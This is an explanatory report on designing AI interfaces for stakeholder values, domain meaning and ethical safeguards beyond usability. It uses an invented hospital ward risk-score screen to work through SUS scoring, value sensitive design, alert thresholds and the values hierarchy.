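# Designing AI interfaces for stakeholder values, domain meaning and ethical safeguards, beyond usability

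## What AI interfaces do, and what usability leaves out

An AI interface is everything through which people interact with an AI system, including the screen layout, message wording, alerts, defaults (settings that apply until someone changes them) and, in a chatbot, the persona. Designers usually judge interfaces by their usability, meaning how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily the intended users reach their goals with a system. Many researchers think an AI interface should also reflect the values of everyone the system affects and the concepts of the field it serves, and should contain safeguards against harm. Others reply that a usable interface is enough if the underlying model behaves well.

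### Interface and model

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, defines a user interface as all the hardware and software parts of an interactive system that give the user information and controls for specific tasks. This definition fits screens and buttons more easily than chatbots, because much of what a chatbot user encounters is the way the chatbot talks. People who test chatbots already treat persona as part of the interface. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026), experts rated a chat assistant on the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, whose 16 items cover personality and engagement as well as navigation and error handling.

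The model is the component that turns inputs into outputs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and finds the boundary between "model" and "system" unclear in many of them. It proposes that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. The European Commission also counts an interface as a system component, based on a recital to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, under which a model needs further parts to become a system. Sun and colleagues also cite a Chinese case in which the court had to distinguish the model from the system. It convicted the developers of an app named AlienChat for producing obscene material, and found them at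 fault rather than the underlying model because components around the model had elicited the behaviour.

AI interfaces also have to handle unpredictable errors. A face recognition system's outputs are statistical guesses, so it misidentifies people unpredictably, whereas a web form rejects a badly typed email address every time and shows the user why. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) concludes that users need to understand such a system's limits and have some way to override it.

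In an invented example, a hospital ward has a screen at the nurses' station. A model uses each patient's vital signs and blood results to compute a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the coming hours. When a score passes a threshold, the patient's row turns red and a tone sounds. The nurse taps "accept", which pages a doctor, or "dismiss". Someone other than the model's developers probably decided where to set the threshold, to show a number without reasons, and to make "accept" the bigger button. A second hospital could buy the same model and give its nurses a quite different screen.

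### Usability and how evaluators test it

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an earlier part of the same series, gives the usual definition of usability. Usability is the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with a system effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve those goals. Efficiency relates the results to the resources used, typically time, effort, money and materials. Satisfaction is how well the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations.

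The definition repeats "specified" because usability in this sense is an outcome of use, not a property of the product, so the same screen can suit one group and not another. Brooke, who chaired the group that drafted the standard's 1998 edition, gives the original Unix command line as an example in the retrospective *SUS*. Its two-letter commands baffle most people, but they suited the computer scientists who wrote them for their own use on noisy teletypes that printed ten characters a second.

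On the ward, an evaluator would give nurses simulated patients, time them, count how many cases each nurse handles correctly, and then hand out a questionnaire, often the System Usability Scale (SUS). Brooke devised SUS in the 1980s at the computer maker Digital Equipment. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) gives the first as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently". For odd-numbered statements, which praise the system, the evaluator subtracts 1 from the user's answer. For even-numbered ones, which criticise it, the evaluator subtracts the answer from 5. The evaluator then adds up the ten results and multiplies by 2.5 to get a score between 0 and 100. Brooke added the multiplication for marketing, having found that managers understood a scale of 0 to 100 more readily than one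 of 10 to 50. The average system scores about 68, and a user who ticks the middle box throughout produces a 50, but these scores are not percentages.

All ten SUS statements concern the user's own experience of the system, not whether its output was correct or what happened to anyone else. Brooke reports only a modest correlation between SUS scores and task performance. He also recalls that users' opinions were not a major factor in his earlier work on decision support for doctors and displays for industrial plant operators, because safety depended on whether people reached the right conclusion.

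Researchers who use the scale carefully keep within these limits. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of mindfulness training with 45 participants, a website averaged 69.5 on the SUS, a chatbot 76.7, and an AI platform informed by dialectical behaviour therapy 73.4. The researchers took the results as preliminary support for usability and acceptability, but explicitly not for clinical efficacy. The ranking of the three also means little with so few people and standard deviations of 12 to 14 points.

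Generative AI makes usability scores harder to interpret. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (Park, Dillmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews four of the team's own laboratory studies, on in-car assistants and image tools. In one study, follow-up interviews showed that participants' SUS ratings often reflected the system's false statements, delays or erratic output rather than the interface design. Four studies by one team are limited evidence, but the problem seems likely wherever the model's output fills most of the screen.

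### From users to everyone the system affects

Usability testing is part of a wider practice called human-centred design. Under ISO's six principles, designers start from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments; involve users throughout; let evaluation with users drive the design; repeat the cycle as they learn; address the whole user experience; and work in multidisciplinary teams. The practice used to be called user-centred design. ISO prefers "human" to stress that the approach also addresses people whom designers do not typically think of as users, but acknowledges that the two terms often mean the same thing in practice. This is understandable because ISO still defines the aim as making systems more usable, and four of the six principles mention users by name, although its guidance on the first tells designers to identify groups whom the system affects indirectly.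 The term is even looser in AI. Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, collected 81 definitions of human-centred AI and extracted 78 different attributes from them.

Value sensitive design, a method for considering human values throughout a design process, offers more exact terms. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but rarely or never use it. On the invented ward, the nurses are direct stakeholders, and the patients and their families are indirect ones. ISO's "user" is slightly broader than "direct stakeholder". It includes anyone who uses the system's output, such as a doctor who answers the page but never sees the screen, though it does not clearly include the patient.

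A value is something people consider important in life and have reason to protect, such as privacy, autonomy or fairness. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning used the word broadly enough to include morning tea and a walk in the woods. By 2017, Friedman and colleagues had put the focus on ethics and morality. A value tension arises when a design choice serves one value or group but harms another. If the ward screen faces the corridor so that nurses can spot a red row from anywhere, patients are safer, but every visitor can read their names and see who is doing badly.

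Domain semantics are an interface's representation of the objects, relations, limits and meanings that people in a field work with. Nurses, for example, consider a patient's usual blood pressure and the drug given an hour ago that would have lowered it. They also consider that an oxygen level that would be alarming in most people is the target for some with chronic lung disease. A screen can show this context or only a number, such as "73".

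An ethical safeguard is an interface feature meant to prevent harm or protect a right, such as a disclosure, a warning, a delay or a way to contest a result. The ward screen might require nurses to record their own judgement before the score appears. It might also add a line to the patient's notes disclosing that an AI score contributed to a decision and naming someone who can review it.

The last two terms describe what users do with AI output. Overreliance is measured as the share of wrong outputs that users follow, and underreliance as the share of correct outputs that they reject.

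| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse follows it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| The nurse rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Each column has its own total, so a nurse who always follows the screen shows no underreliance and complete overreliance. "Wrong" includes both a red row for a stable patient and a plain row for one about to collapse.

Underuse of an AI system and overreliance on it can occur in the same hospital. *UX Matters* (Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues) describes a scenario "inspired by true events" in which some clinicians resist a system for recommending treatments because it adds to their workload, while others accept its recommendations even when they are wrong. The resulting errors harm patients, especially women, because the system performs worse for them. *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen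 Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, 2023), a statement by 26 experts, links both too much and too little trust to the opacity of AI methods.

### How a usable ward screen can fail

In a usability test of the ward screen, nurses might deal with each flag in seconds, complete every task and rate the screen well above the SUS average.

Doctors may respond quickly to an AI system's flags because they accept every one. When a flag is wrong, a doctor goes to a stable patient while another patient waits, but an evaluator who counts responses to flags still records the task as fast and successful.

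The score may also have no clinical meaning. A nurse who sees 73 can tell that this patient ranks above one with a 60, but not whether the cause is bleeding, infection or a loose sensor, each of which calls for a different response. The nurse can find the screen easy to read and still not know what to do for the patient.

Patients cannot contest their scores. A patient with a low score may wait longest for a doctor without knowing that the score exists or whom to ask for a review. The nurses' satisfaction ratings will not measure this problem, and nobody surveys the patients.

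The design may also reward attention to the screen. If managers track how fast nurses answer flags, nurses will learn to watch the rows and spend less time at the beds, where an experienced nurse might notice grey skin or confusion before any measurement changes. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues describe a similar hazard in training models, where optimising a narrowly defined outcome can sacrifice values that nobody included.

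How many of these problems count as usability problems depends on how broadly one defines usability. ISO says it covers more than ease of use. An evaluator who specified the goal as "patients who deteriorate get treatment in time" would count the wrong flags as failures of effectiveness, and perhaps the meaningless score too. The patient's inability to appeal is harder to classify this way. ISO puts some such problems under a separate heading, "avoidance of harm from use", which it lists with usability, accessibility and user experience as a component of human-centred quality. This heading covers harm to any stakeholder, but only harm to health, safety, finances or the environment, not to privacy or autonomy.

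### The thesis and its strongest rival

This report examines two claims about AI interfaces. The first is that they should build in the values of the people they affect, the semantics of the field they serve, and ethical safeguards. The second is that they should be judged by more than ease of use and task performance. A hospital could accept the second claim without the first, for instance by measuring overreliance among its nurses but choosing not to add safeguards to the interface.

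The strongest alternative to designing interfaces for values beyond usability is the view that good usability and a well-behaved model are enough. On this view, the ward's problems begin with wrong flags and unexplained numbers, and the solution is a more accurate model that shows clinical reasons and its own uncertainty. Usability testing in ISO's full sense, against clinical goals, would then reveal any problems the nurses still have. A patient's right to challenge a decision would depend on hospital policy and law, regardless of the screen's design. People who hold this view also want to prevent harm, but mostly through how the model is trained and how the hospital is run. They expect extra safeguards in the interface to take up nurses' time and change little for patients.

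## Arguments for and against building values into interfaces

People who think that good usability and a well-behaved model are enough must think that the interface adds little of moral importance. Their critics make four main arguments. All four give designers reason to think about values, but some give more guidance than others on what to build.

### Whether an interface can be neutral

The most general argument is that nobody can design a neutral interface:

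1. Every interface arranges its options somehow, so that one comes first, one is the default and another takes an extra click.
2. The arrangement affects what people do, whatever the designer intended.
3. Those effects help some people and harm others.
4. Designers therefore make a choice with moral consequences whenever they arrange an interface, even if they do not notice it.

Mwadime (2026), in *The Imbalanced User-AI Relationships as an Ethical Failure of Front-End Design*, gives the example of a clinical tool that shows the recommended drug in bold above everything else, with the box for prescribing it already ticked. A clinician who disagrees has to untick it, so the vendor has made it easier to prescribe the drug by mistake. Leaving the box empty would instead make it easier for a clinician in a hurry to omit a drug the patient needs.

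The best-known version of this argument predates AI interfaces. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) argued that physical things can settle questions of power and authority. His most famous example is the roughly two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, the New York planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep twelve-foot buses, and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them to the beach, off his parkways.

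The story about Moses's bridges may be false. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it counterfactual and traces it to a biography of Moses that relied on two interviews, one with a planner speaking almost half a century after the event. In Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), the French sociologist agrees that Moses planned the bridges to keep trucks out, but dismisses the charge about bus passengers as ideology.

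Winner's less famous examples are better comparisons for interfaces because they involve harm that nobody intended. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. The machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner also points to the buses, buildings and pavements that kept disabled people out of public life, mostly because of long neglect.

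In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum applied similar reasoning to computers, calling a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They identified three sources of bias, which Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) summarise in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes, and people usually build it into a system unconsciously. Technical bias comes from constraints such as having to turn a human quality into a number. Emergent bias appears in use, for instance when the users differ from the ones the designer imagined.

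Airline booking in the 1980s is an early example of values built into an interface. According to Knowt's *Bias in Computer Systems Notes*, study notes on Friedman and Nissenbaum's work, the American and United reservation systems favoured journeys on a single carrier and showed only a few options per screen. Customers ended up with a flight from the first screen 90% of the time. That figure is second-hand, and it does not show how many bookings the ranking changed, because a fair ranking would also put good flights first.

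The opposing view is that values lie in how people use things, not in the things themselves. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who notes that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has made the fullest case for this view. In the reconstruction Miller gives in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt argues that if artefacts contain values in any non-trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts. Since people cannot do this, he concludes that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only trivially. Pitt imagines someone holding the blueprint of a Moses overpass, which gives a height and many other numbers, and asks where on it the value is.

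Miller replies that a value can be present without anyone noticing it. City benches with high bars between the seats stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never think about the bars. Miller also proposes a test by which an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

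Heyndels finds these replies unconvincing and thinks Pitt is wrong to describe artefacts as mere physical objects. Nobody can explain what a hammer is without saying what it is for, and people can discover what things are for by ordinary investigation. Heyndels adds that unintended harmful functions can also make an artefact value-laden. Since Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, one possible counterexample would refute him, whether or not Moses really built one.

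The pre-ticked box would probably fail Miller's test, because it can also reasonably be justified as saving time whenever the recommendation is right. Miller's test gives only a sufficient condition, so failing it leaves open whether the box itself embodies values. The argument about interfaces does not depend on the answer, because its premises are about effects. Pitt could accept all of them and still insist that the values belong to the vendor who ticked the box. If anything, that view makes it harder for the vendor to deny responsibility for the result.

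A more practical difficulty is that the effects of a design depend on its surroundings. As Joerges recounts, Latour observed that automatic doors hinder anyone carrying packages, even millionaires, and concluded that the power of things comes from how they combine with other things. A pre-ticked box may do little on a ward where a pharmacist checks every prescription. Designers therefore have to test a design where people work, because they cannot judge its effects from the screen alone.

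### Satisfied users and everyone else

The next argument concerns what usability tests measure:

1. Usability tests measure whether users reach their goals and how they feel about doing so.
2. Users can be satisfied with something that is bad for them.
3. The tests do not measure what happens to people who never use the system.
4. Good results therefore do not show that an interface is good for the people it affects.

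The evidence that satisfied users misjudge their own welfare is mixed. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and more intensive companionship use was associated with lower well-being. They conclude that relying on chatbots in place of people is dangerous, but loneliness could cause both the heavy use and the low well-being. They also cite a study in which users benefited from feeling attended to, whether by a human or an AI. Together, these findings support only the more modest claim that satisfaction and well-being differ, so a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

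The case for counting non-users is much stronger. Ghosh and colleagues describe websites that turn an uploaded picture of someone into a fake nude image, and people who reply to a stranger's social media post by asking the chatbot Grok to undress the person in it. Such a tool could score very well on the System Usability Scale, and its ease of use is a large part of the harm because an abuser no longer needs any technical skill. Value sensitive design includes indirect stakeholders partly to correct what Simon and colleagues call a frequent neglect of non-users.

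Those who favor fixing the model first can fairly reply that a model that refuses to undress people solves most of this problem, whatever its interface. The example shows that usability is the wrong test, but it doesn't show that the remedy belongs in the interface.

For interfaces that do need changing, Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen (2026) suggest different measures of success in *Resisting Humanization*. They think reducing emotional dependence may be a better aim for AI tools for survivors of gender-based violence than maximising engagement or perceived warmth. They do not measure either one, but a team that tracks only engagement would count a survivor's growing dependence on a chatbot as success.

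### Understanding and contesting an AI's output

Rossi and colleagues and Mwadime both wrote for a 2026 workshop on "ethics at the front-end", meaning the part of a system that people see and use. They object that AI ethics has concentrated on data, training and algorithms. Their shared argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most people encounter a model only through an interface.
2. The interface determines how much they learn about the reasons for an output and its uncertainty, and what they can say in response.
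3. An accurate and unbiased model can still have an interface that tells people nothing and accepts no reply.
4. Improving the model therefore cannot by itself ensure that people can understand or contest its output.

Mwadime uses the term "asymmetric legibility" for an imbalance in which the system can read and act on what users enter, but users cannot examine its reasoning. Mwadime's example is a telemedicine chat service in Africa, where an AI suggests replies and care steps inside the conversation between patient and clinician. Patients choose from preset prompts and cannot correct a misreading in their own words. Clinicians can override a suggestion, but they cannot see which of the patient's answers produced it or what information is missing.

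Mwadime would add an expandable panel headed "why this recommendation?", a free-text field for context, a visible override button, and confidence levels shown beside alternative care pathways. Mwadime asserts that these features would not make the recommendations less useful or the system perform worse, but does not test this, and each feature gives a busy clinician more to read or do.

Rossi and colleagues describe front-end design as a form of "procedural ethics", in which designers put values such as autonomy and informed trust into practice through how a system interacts with people as well as through its internal logic. By comparison, a defendant in court is entitled to hear the case and answer it even if the verdict would have been correct without this. On the invented ward, a patient whose low risk score is accurate has suffered no medical harm, but still has no way to ask about the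 score.

In this sense, the front-end argument shows that a good model is not sufficient, but it does not show that a good interface is. A "request a review" button is useless unless the hospital employs someone to do the review, so those who argue for hospital policy and law are partly right.

Chatbots also blur the line between front end and model. Rossi and colleagues support their concern about humanlike design with a 2025 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher on warmth in language models, in which the warmth came from training. Because developers partly determine a chatbot's manner through training, they can solve some ethical problems in the interface by changing how they train the model.

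### Chat as a value choice

Ghosh and colleagues go further and question the format in which most people now use AI:

1. Developers could offer AI through other interfaces, such as sliders, structured queries, simulations or tools built for one task.
2. A chatbot typically gives a single fluent answer and rarely signals that the answer is open to dispute.
3. This is convenient, but it hides alternatives and discourages checking.
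4. Making chat the standard interface therefore puts convenience and generality ahead of other values, such as accountability and fit with a particular field.

They contrast chatbots with search engines, which list several sources for the user to compare. Chatbot users who want another perspective have to realise that one exists and work out how to ask for it. Conversation itself also encourages trust. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found that people felt understood by his therapist program ELIZA, even though they knew it was only matching patterns in their sentences.

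However, much of the harm that Ghosh and colleagues describe does not come from chat. They divide AI harms into model, interface and deployment layers. In one study they cite, models from different companies were asked for a metaphor for time, and all gave one of the same two answers. They attribute this to shared training data and methods, so it would persist if the user pressed a button instead of typing a question. The water and electricity that data centres use belong to the deployment layer, and a popular image editor would need them too. Even the fake-nude websites work by photo upload, without a conversation.

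The remaining concerns about chat are its single answer, air of authority and humanlike manner. Search has less of an advantage here than it seems to, because lists, such as those on the airline screens, also direct people to whatever comes first. Chat also lets people object in their own words, which Mwadime wants for telemedicine patients. Ghosh and colleagues argue, however, that this leaves the work to the user and that objecting may not change the answer much.

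Ghosh and colleagues concede that chat helps people with certain disabilities, language learners, and people who struggle with conventional computer interfaces. They object to making chat the universal format but accept it as one option among several. They recommend more task-specific tools, as well as better chatbots that give several answers to questions with no single right one.

### Paternalism

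The most familiar objection to building values into interfaces is that it is paternalistic. Adults are entitled to make their own decisions, including bad ones. An interface that withholds or delays what users want, for their own good, interferes with those decisions. On this view, designers should give users what they ask for.

Designers have to choose some default, so a common reply is that they might as well choose a good one. But having to choose does not entitle them to pick the default that matches their own idea of a good life. They could instead pick what most users would choose for themselves, or ask users.

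A better reply is that many safeguards are not paternalistic. A tool that refuses to make a nude image from a stranger's photo restricts the user to protect the stranger. Other safeguards give users more choice. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple's iOS 13 let iPhone users make an app ask each time it wanted their location, where earlier versions had offered only "never", "while using the app" and "always".

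An earlier Apple change was harder to defend on these grounds. Some apps worked out people's locations from the hardware addresses of devices their iPhones connected to. In 2017 Apple blocked apps from reading those addresses. This protected privacy but broke network tools that used the addresses legitimately, and the people who relied on those tools had no say in the decision.

The objection is strongest when the only reason a design denies users something they want is to protect them. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that survivors of gender-based violence may seek empathy from an AI system. But Chayn, the nonprofit whose tools they discuss, refuses to present its AI as a friend or companion, because users might come to depend on it or feel safer than they are. Whether that refusal is justified depends on how likely those harms are and on whether survivors can find human support elsewhere.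 Appeals to autonomy alone cannot settle the question, because a person who mistakes a program for a human is not making a well-informed choice.

### Whose values, and whether they are right

Designers who accept that they should consider values still have to decide whose values to consider. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, notes that stakeholders can disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means and what it requires of a design.

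US judges and parole officers used software called COMPAS to assess whether a defendant would reoffend. As Simon and colleagues recount, ProPublica journalists found in 2016 that it overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Both sides claimed to want fairness but disagreed about what it meant, so a designer who told a judge that a score was "fair" would have had to choose between their definitions.

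Van de Poel's main reply relies on what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. A nurse might want patients' names off a screen facing the corridor out of respect for privacy, while the hospital's lawyer wants them off to avoid a lawsuit. When no design satisfies everyone, the parties have to negotiate. Van de Poel warns that the result may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect marginalised people and future generations.

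Stakeholders could be wrong about what is valuable even if they all agree. Van de Poel points out that some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, which does not make discrimination valuable. This is a version of the problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Interviews and surveys establish what people value, but that may not be worth pursuing, so they cannot establish what a design ought to serve.

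In *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*, Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) find this problem throughout the critical literature, including a 2011 paper by Manders-Huits. They conclude that value sensitive design lacks an ethical principle for deciding which values create obligations. It relies instead on stakeholders' endorsement, which cannot justify putting one value ahead of another when they conflict.

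The objection is sound, and it also limits the case against usability. Critics who argue that user satisfaction doesn't prove an interface is good must also accept that a survey of users' values doesn't prove it.

Van de Poel accepts the point and says designers should question stakeholders' values by asking what reasons there are to pursue each one, deliberating about this with others, and consulting laws and professional codes. This does not supply the missing ethical theory, but doctors and judges also decide without one, and society asks them to give reasons and answer for the results.

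Van de Wal and colleagues want something similar for government data systems. They consider value sensitive design necessary for finding out which values are at stake, but insufficient for decisions that bind the public. A hospital that scores every patient is in much the same position. It needs to consult people, and it needs someone with the authority to make decisions and the obligation to explain them.

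### Power and competition

Designers may know what they ought to build but be unable to build it, because someone else often sets the limits they work within. Jacobs and colleagues quote Friedman and Hendry, who acknowledge in their 2019 book on value sensitive design that how best to account for power "remains an open question". If value sensitive design addresses only the designer, it will not affect the most important choices.

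Apple decides which data an iPhone app can reach, what permission it must request and whether it appears in the store. App developers can always collect less data, but Apple otherwise largely determines privacy on the iPhone. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that it is nearly impossible for app developers in this situation to use value sensitive design meaningfully. They studied phone platforms and blockchains rather than AI, but a company that builds its product on another firm's model is similarly dependent, as is a hospital that buys a ward screen it cannot alter.

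Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, makes the same complaint about technology companies. Researchers keep producing tools to help tech workers consider values, but usually overlook the organisational politics that determine whether those workers can act on those values. Wong proposes designing infrastructures for values and ethics work, so that the surrounding processes can be redesigned too.

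Jacobs and colleagues suggest applying value sensitive design to the platform itself, where one decision affects every app. They also want competition authorities and other regulators to deal with monopolies that no design team could challenge. In making these proposals, they concede that a method for designers is too weak on its own. The case for considering values is no weaker, but more of the responsibility falls on whoever controls the defaults.

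Commercial competition creates a related difficulty, because people annoyed by a safeguard may switch to a product without it. The careful developer then loses customers, who are left without the protection. Kereopa-Yorke (2025), in *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability*, argues that market incentives often conflict with security and transparency, and compares the visible designs of several chatbots. An earlier version of ChatGPT had a prominent column headed "Limitations", while newer interfaces give their disclaimers much less space. Companies may have feared putting users off, or they may have decided that nobody read the column. The change does not show that anyone left because of it.

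This objection is stronger when users can easily switch products. A nurse cannot choose a different alarm system at work, but someone who dislikes a companion app's reminders can download another app in a minute. A law that binds every competitor would reduce the problem, although Ghosh and colleagues note that legislation on sexual deepfakes has lagged well behind the tools.

### Usability as an ethical good

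The last objection is that usability is itself an ethical matter. An interface that people cannot operate excludes them from whatever it controls, and that exclusion can be unjust. Winner made this point about disabled Americans, whose movement in the 1970s showed how many ordinary buildings and machines shut them out, and he concluded that justice required a remedy. On this view, making a system easy to use already does ethical good, and every added warning or confirmation step may undo some of it. These steps are hardest for people who read slowly, type with difficulty or are at the end of a night shift.

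This is a good reason to count ease of use among the values at stake and to treat a safeguard's drawbacks as morally important, but it doesn't justify considering only usability. A plain-language interface that lets a disabled person edit a photo also lets an abuser make a fake one, and a test of how easily each completes the task would count both as successes.

### From a duty to a design

The arguments from non-neutrality and from welfare support a duty to consider values. Under that duty, designers must ask whom an arrangement affects and measure more than satisfaction, but these arguments do not determine whether the box should start ticked. The argument about chat supports a duty to justify using chat for a given task. The front-end argument comes closest to supporting a specific requirement, because people cannot contest a decision without some account of it and someone to hear the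 complaint. Even so, a panel on the screen, a printed letter and a staffed phone line could all meet that requirement.

To justify a particular feature, its supporters also need evidence that it works and a judgement that its benefit outweighs its drawbacks. On the invented ward, the hospital might make nurses record their own assessment before they see the risk score. This could reduce overreliance, but it would take time with every patient, including the many whose scores are correct. If nurses entered arbitrary text just to dismiss the box, the hospital would have no reason to keep the feature, but it would still have to address the wrong flags.

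## How values and domain knowledge become interface requirements

A designer who accepts a duty to consider values still has to decide what to put on the screen. Researchers have developed several procedures for turning values and professional knowledge into requirements, which are specific, checkable statements of what a system must do. The invented ward screen is a good test of these procedures because the hospital has to make a hard decision about how high a patient's risk score must be before the row turns red.

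### The alert threshold

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, and that the hospital can choose between two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients found | 40 | 30 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alerts | 95 | 38 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 44% |

The low threshold finds ten more patients and produces 57 more false alerts, or 5.7 for each extra patient found. Dividing all 95 false alerts by all 40 patients gives 2.4, which makes the low threshold look better, but 30 of those patients would turn red under either setting. If finding a patient in time has benefit *B* and a false alert does harm *C*, the low threshold is better only when *B* is more than 5.7 times *C*.

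Usability testing cannot supply that ratio. On ISO's three measures, the low threshold scores better for effectiveness, while the high one scores better for efficiency and, because nurses get fewer alarms, probably for satisfaction. The standard gives no rule for weighing these measures against each other. Testing against a clinical goal such as timely treatment still involves the choice, because leaving false alerts out of that goal means choosing the low threshold.

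Testing can inform the choice of threshold. If a false alert takes staff ten minutes, the 57 extra false alerts take nine and a half hours, or 57 minutes for each additional patient found. Months of observation might also show that nurses ignore alerts when more of them are false. If they acted on fewer than three-quarters of the correct alerts, the low threshold would help fewer than 30 patients, and a higher threshold would do better if nurses always acted on its alerts. Unless their response falls that far, somebody has to judge how many needless calls are worth making to find one more patient.

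### Value sensitive design

Friedman and colleagues describe value sensitive design as a combination of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. A team moves back and forth among them.

In a conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the system affects and what is at stake for them. Friedman and colleagues suggest listing as many groups of indirect stakeholders as possible, then giving priority to groups that the system affects strongly, especially where a moral issue arises, and to large groups that it affects somewhat. On the ward, the strongly affected group includes the ten patients whom only the low threshold would find, who have the most to lose. The larger group includes the many stable patients who lose some sleep when staff wake them for needless checks. The team also needs to consider relatives, doctors on call, and patients whose nurse has gone to answer a false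 alert. The Value Sensitive Design website's *About VSD* describes a set of tokens that help teams notice people a project has excluded. In a hospital, these might be patients who don't speak the staff's language.

The team next lists the benefits and harms for each group and matches them to values. For example, waking a patient affects rest, and a name that visitors can read affects privacy. The team then writes a working definition of a few sentences for each important value.

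In an empirical investigation, interviewers check these ideas with the people concerned, typically by asking whether a feature is all right and then why, often more than once. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who accepts video monitoring that lets the family know when visitors come, but does not want them to know who the visitors are. The person explains that there might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. The first answer reveals a tension between reassurance and control, and the second shows that the person is defending privacy.

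Teams also use value scenarios, short stories about a technology after it has been in wide use for some time. In one, a widowed father secretly installs a tracking app on his teenage son's phone after a colleague says parents who don't are negligent. He learns things about the son's best friend that the friend's parents probably don't know. Then the son finds out about the app, and his relationship with his father never recovers. A usability test of the app would have involved the father and perhaps the son, but not the friend. In another project, researchers asked homeless young people to write their own stories about phones and safety. One would use a phone to record police harassment, while another thought calling the police might get the caller beaten up for snitching.

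A scenario for the ward might be set two years after installation, when the newer nurses have never worked without the screen. A woman tells a nurse that her father is not himself. His row on the screen is not highlighted, so the nurse reassures her, and he collapses that night. The accuracy figures already include him as a missed patient, but they don't record that his daughter noticed a change and had no way to get it acted on. Designers could derive from this a requirement that relatives can obtain a review whatever the patient's score.

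Technical investigations examine how particular designs support or hinder values. Friedman and colleagues advise teams to write down how each trade-off affects different groups. Researchers found that live displays of an outdoor scene had possible physiological benefits for workers in windowless offices. But the people walking through the scene, especially women, risked losing privacy and security.

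Friedman and colleagues recommend treating most value tensions as constraints on a design rather than as choices between two options. On the ward, the team could add a third colour, amber, for the 67 patients between the two thresholds, ten of whom will deteriorate. An amber alert would be silent, and a nurse would look at the patient soon. Patients above the high threshold would be shown in red and trigger the tone. The team can also change the organisation along with the software. In one software company, the designers of a shared knowledge base planned anonymous posting together with a policy on whether contributions would count in performance reviews. A hospital could likewise employ a nurse to answer alerts for several wards, which would reduce the burden of each false alert.

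When options remain, a team can apply a procedure called value dams and flows. It removes any option to which a small share of stakeholders, usually 7 to 10%, strongly object, and then favours the options that many people like. Researchers used it with heart patients, who looked at rough mock-ups of security measures for implanted devices, including a password tattooed on the skin. The procedure suits features that a designer can leave out, such as patients' names on a screen facing the corridor. It works badly for the threshold, because the screen must have some setting, and a tenth of the nurses might object to the low one and a tenth of the patients to the high one. The result also depends on who takes part. In a survey of 95 staff and five patients, an option to which every patient strongly objected could stay in, because the patients make up only 5% of the respondents. Friedman and colleagues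 acknowledge that the right cut-off is an open research question.

### The values hierarchy

Value sensitive design produces a good deal of material about what matters to people, and a team still has to turn it into specifications. Delft Design for Values (2018) credits Van de Poel with proposing the values hierarchy to engineers in 2013 as a systematic way to do this. The hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm, as *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) explains, is a property or capability that the technology should have in order to support the value. For the ward screen, one branch might read:

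- **Value:** privacy.
- **Norm:** people passing the nurses' station cannot connect a name with a medical risk.
- **Requirement:** the side of the screen that faces the corridor shows bed numbers and colours, without names or scores.

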